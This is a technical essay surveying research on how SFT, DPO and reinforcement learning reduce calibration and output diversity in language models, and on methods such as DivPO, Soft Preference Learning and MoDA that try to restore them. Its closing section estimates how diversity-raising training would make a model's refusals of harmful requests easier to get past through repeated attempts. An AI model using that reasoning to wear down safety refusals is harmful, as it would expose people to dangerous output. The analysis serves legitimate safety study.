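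*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and GRPO by training Qwen3-4B on identical data with each method. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas DPO and GRPO made calibration worse.

The exact solution for DPO suggests why. Suppose the training labels favour answer A 60% of the time on a certain kind of two-option question. SFT learns to give A a probability of 60%. DPO treats each label as a preference for one answer over the other, so it multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At the experiment's beta of 0.05, the multiplier is about 3,300, so a model that started out undecided would give A a probability of 99.97%. Even at a beta of 1, repeated rounds with an updated reference would overshoot the labels, as in the two-answer example.

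Real training may stop well short of these figures, and the choice of pairs probably mattered too. For school arithmetic and trivia questions, the rejected response was blank. Such pairs teach a model to prefer the correct answer to a blank one, but they don't directly compare right and wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model about as overconfident as it was before. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on commonsense questions and a content-moderation dataset. SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7% on the questions and 4% on moderation. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average, but its confidence hardly differed from the starting model's and was still close to 100% for most predictions. The rewards were based on correct decisions, not on preferences between responses.

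Good calibration is also a different goal from a good refusal boundary. If a model estimates a 70% chance that a request is harmful, its developer wouldn't want it to refuse at random seven times out of ten. The developer might prefer that it consistently refuse, give a cautious partial answer or ask what the user needs. Calibrated confidence would help identify the request as borderline, but the developer would still have to decide how abruptly the model's behaviour should change near the boundary.

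## Ways to keep or recover diversity

A model that always tells the same coffee joke may still tell others if someone asks differently, in which case a new prompt is enough. If it has lost its other jokes, only more training can help. Resetting the weights, keeping old comparisons and broadening the SFT data may all preserve diversity indirectly, but several newer methods build it into the training objective.

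### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for five responses instead of one, with a probability for each. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, which moves the model further from its usual answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training narrows a model's answer to each prompt separately. A model asked for a joke will most likely give the stock joke, but if asked for a range of jokes, it will most likely list several different ones. In creative writing, requesting a range of responses made them 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. More capable models gained more. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, although quality fell when they requested too many responses at once.

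Models asked directly for a US state repeatedly answered California or Texas. When a new prompt had Claude 4 Sonnet write down a probability for each state, those probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in a large collection of training text.

The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, so at least that much had survived training. The remaining third may be lost, or a different prompt may recover it. Each joke in a list of five depends on the ones before it, so the list is not equivalent to five separate attempts. A request for a single joke still produces the stock one.

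The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may matter less than the number of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method, on simple questions, with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers for GPT-4o and 92% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78% and 89%. Much of that gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a plain request put there covered only 76% and 83%.

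### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why preference training narrows models: people like text that is familiar and predictable. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \tau \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\tau$ is the strength of the taste for typical text. To estimate $\tau$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that labellers had rated equally correct. The response that the base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\tau$ at about 0.6. Some of that may be deserved, since a clearer response can be both more probable and more helpful.

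This bias changes the odds between equally good answers, which the idealised model preserves, because one exact round raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1 + \tau/\beta$. Zhang and colleagues analyse only one round, but if the reference is updated each round and labellers' idea of typical text stays fixed, the power after $T$ rounds is $1 + T\tau/\beta$. If $\tau = \beta/2$, a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 65–35 after one round and 81–19 after five.

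### Describing a range of answers without producing it

A model can sometimes describe a distribution it fails to sample from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

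Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step instructions for sampling, brought it no lower than 0.43. When the model instead wrote out the whole distribution in one call, the distance was 0.03, but the prompt had stated the target, so the model had to do little more than copy it.

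A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. When GPT-4o answered as 100 imagined people, the distance between its answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When Jang and colleagues asked it directly for the share of people who would choose each option, the distance was 0.22. The model therefore had information about the range of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect. Having that information doesn't mean it can argue well for each view.

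The distance in OLMo 2 was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RL. These are different stages of training, not repeated rounds. Increasing the weight change from SFT by a quarter raised the distance from 0.32 to 0.41, and removing the change restored the base model's behaviour.

For uses that need a separate answer from each imagined person, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the wording of the question between calls. This reduced the distance from the survey results by 21%. The variety comes from brittleness, because GPT-4o changes its answer in response to details that shouldn't matter. A model more robust to wording would therefore benefit less.

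Rewording a prompt doesn't always recover diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests removing hints about how to solve maths problems. Without the hints, a measure of how many different solutions appear among eight correct answers rose by 0.2 to 0.8 for GPT-5.4 and by about 0.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that the researchers trained themselves kept giving much the same solutions. Those models may have lost the alternatives, or they might still have produced them with a different prompt.

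### When instructions stop working

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. One is default collapse, where a model nearly always takes the same perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. The other is loss of steerability, the model's ability to take another perspective when asked.

They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, each with two opposing sides. For every dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, using only multiple-choice questions. They then tested each copy on new questions in three ways: with a neutral prompt, with an instruction to follow a given side, and with a request to identify which answer matched that side.

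The table gives averages over the twelve copies of Llama 3.1. The last column shows the averages after a further stage of SFT that trained the models only to match answers to sides.

| Share of new questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After matching practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
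| Matches answers to both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After the one-sided training, instructions to take the other side almost never worked. A small amount of retraining on practice questions restored the ability, mostly without changing which side the model took by default. Brief retraining can therefore recover some answers that prompts no longer can. The practice questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so recovery may be harder in other settings.

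The loss was also much smaller when the models wrote freely. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction, responses to requests for the untrained side scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after. The models could still argue for a view they no longer selected from two options, so a multiple-choice test alone would badly understate the range of views they can still express.

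The strength of the penalty also affected default collapse and steerability differently. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, nearly every answer took the trained side by default at every beta, but steerability stayed above 80% at a beta of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. In the idealised model, forty rounds at a beta of 2, with the reference updated each round, have the same effect as one round at 0.05. Real training may not follow that rule. In the free-text tests after RLHF, steerability fell with longer training, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this.

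Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once and collected no new preferences during training, so they didn't test repeated rounds. Steerability also differs from robustness, because a steerable model changes its answer when the instruction changes, and a robust model keeps its answer when only the wording does.

### Preferring rare answers among the good ones

Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, also takes account of how common each response is. Suppose a model produces these six story ideas:

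| Story idea | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper finds an old letter | 9 | 30% |
| A clockmaker is hired to repair a missing hour | 8 | 2% |
| A beekeeper inherits a lawsuit | 7.5 | 6% |
| A detective retires | 5 | 10% |
| A lighthouse keeper looks at the sea | 3 | 20% |
| Garbled text | 1 | 0.1% |

The developer sets a threshold as a share of the reward range. At 25%, ideas that score at least 7 count as good, and those that score at most 3 count as poor. DivPO uses the rarest good idea, the clockmaker, as the preferred response and the most common poor one, the keeper looking at the sea, as the rejected response. Ordinary DPO would use the letter as the preferred response and the garbled text as the rejected one.

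If the developer samples again after clockmakers have become common, some other good idea will be the rarest, so new samples should keep widening the range instead of reinforcing one favourite. The risk is that DivPO never rejects the garbled text in this pool, because it is rare. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to limit this problem.

In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city and job. The diversity score is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. With one fixed batch of training samples, the score was 20% for DPO and 45% for DivPO. With new samples at every training step, DPO's score fell to 9% and DivPO's rose to 54%.

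This experiment is the closest any of these methods came to being tested over repeated rounds. It suggests that fresh samples can speed up narrowing under one rule for choosing pairs and reduce it under another. But it used a single prompt and involved no one's preferences, since the reward checked only whether the format was valid.

The untrained model's score of 24% is not a fair baseline, because only 46% of its outputs were valid and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. Counting different first names avoids some of this problem. The untrained model gave about 1,390 different names in 4,550 valid outputs, DPO with fresh samples gave 1,160 in nearly 10,000, and DivPO with fresh samples gave 5,190 in about as many outputs.

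DivPO lowered quality slightly in the story experiments, which used one fixed batch of samples. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, DivPO with a threshold of 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a reward 6.4% lower. Llama then turned each list into a paragraph. At the same threshold, DivPO's paragraphs had only 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 2% lower. Most of the extra variety in the keywords didn't carry over to the wording of the stories, and the measure can't show whether the plots differed.

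### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the objective instead of the pairs. The KL divergence is a difference between two quantities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes text that the reference finds improbable. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Ordinary preference training gives both the weight $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$:

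$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The exact solution is $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r/\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the effect of every gap in reward.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of $\log 4$. Ordinary training at a beta of 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which gives A a probability of 99.9999%. With $\alpha$ at 1, A's probability is 80%, the same as the share of people who prefer it. The match isn't exact if the reference model favors one answer. For example, if it gave A a probability of only 10%, the result would be 76%.

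Slocum and colleagues consider one round, but using separate weights should help more over several. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, each round keeps a tenth of the previous log-odds before adding the new preference. A's probability rises from 80% to 82% and stays there, even if the reference is updated every round. If both weights were 1, A's probability would be 80% after the first round, 94% after the second and 99.9% after the fifth.

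The setting that matches the population also weakens the reference model's influence, which favors well-formed text. A response that is 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference model gets only a twofold advantage. Matching can also reproduce raters' mistakes. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, probably in large part because of noise. The best results in their experiments came from values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1.

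In Mistral-7B models trained for chat, Soft Preference Learning produced more diverse text at a given level of quality than DPO sampled at higher temperatures. This held for all nine combinations of three quality and three diversity measures, though more refined sampling methods closed the gap on three of them. Very high Soft Preference Learning settings still reduced quality, but the text rarely became nonsense, whereas the DPO model's text did when its temperature was raised.

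Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more of the hardest school arithmetic problems than DPO when both had 128 attempts at each problem. It also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, with similar accuracy. Each of these models had only one round of preference training.

Dierking and colleagues propose a more selective way to represent a divided population. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. Let $c$ be the weight of the new penalty, $q(s)$ the target share of perspective $s$, and $p(s)$ its share under ordinary RLHF. The share at the optimum is proportional to

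$$p(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{c}{\beta + c}.$$

With an even split as the target and equal weight on the two penalties, a view that ordinary training would give 99% ends up with 91%. The penalty also limits compounding across rounds. In the two-answer example with an updated reference, the favoured answer would level off at 73% instead of reaching 99% after five rounds.

In two preliminary runs, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. But the practical version measures the mix across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target by always favouring planning for trips and always favouring flexibility for weddings, with no variety in its answers to either question.

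### Rewarding difference directly

Two methods based on reinforcement learning reward a response for differing from the others in its group. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. Suppose two of four jokes use the same pun about software bugs. Each differs from only two of the other three jokes, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.6. A joke that differs from all three others keeps its full score, so with a quality score of 0.7 it gets a higher reward.

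Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts with ordinary GRPO cut the number of distinct answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, from 5.3 to 2.1. Training with the combined reward raised the number from 5.3 to 5.5. Quality also improved, with a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval of 55%, compared with 49% for GRPO and 32% before training. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

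The second method, MoDA, makes variety optional through the system prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with six system prompts that differ only in a number, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each response receives a bonus for its distance from the most similar response given under another role, but only if its quality passes a threshold set from the original model's answers to that prompt. Without a role number, the model is meant to behave normally.

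Embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four sets of open-ended tasks. Using role numbers without the training increased it much less. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 63% to 73%, although two multiple-choice tests with low starting scores account for most of that gain. On the task of proposing future research papers, variety increased only a little and quality fell slightly. When the model reasoned before answering, diversity rose much further, but quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

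A model can earn the bonus without offering a very broad choice. In one example, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, including *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

The comparisons between methods are also hard to reconcile, and each new method came first in its own paper. In Li and colleagues' tests, their method beat DivPO on both quality and variety. The tests of MoDA used a different model and different tasks, and included two versions of Li and colleagues' method, trained on different prompts. On the general tests, DivPO was more accurate than both versions but more varied than only one.

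Both methods sample new responses throughout training, but neither experiment collected new preferences or ran a second round. *PRISM* (2026), another method that makes variety available on request, comes closer to testing whether variety survives further training, although it uses two different stages in sequence rather than repeated rounds of one. Models prepared with PRISM kept their diversity through reinforcement learning on maths and code, while models that started from standard SFT became less diverse.

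### More variety also means more varied refusals

The published tests of these training methods measure diversity and quality, and in one case calibration. They don't measure whether a model responds consistently when a request is reworded, or how abruptly it moves from helping to refusing.

If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the formulas imply that Soft Preference Learning takes the square root of the odds that ordinary training would produce. A model that would have refused a harmful request 95% of the time would then refuse it only 81% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one answer other than a refusal would rise from 40% to 87%. The boundary would be half as steep, making borderline decisions less abrupt, but irrelevant wording would matter just as much relative to real danger, so the model would be no less brittle.

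A developer could try to confine variety to prompts that call for it. Dierking and colleagues apply their penalty only when a judge model finds that a prompt involves the chosen value, and MoDA's roles are absent unless someone adds them. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some can change its responses to others. For example, OpenAI limited its reward for the Nerdy personality to one system prompt, but the model's mentions of goblins spread to other prompts.
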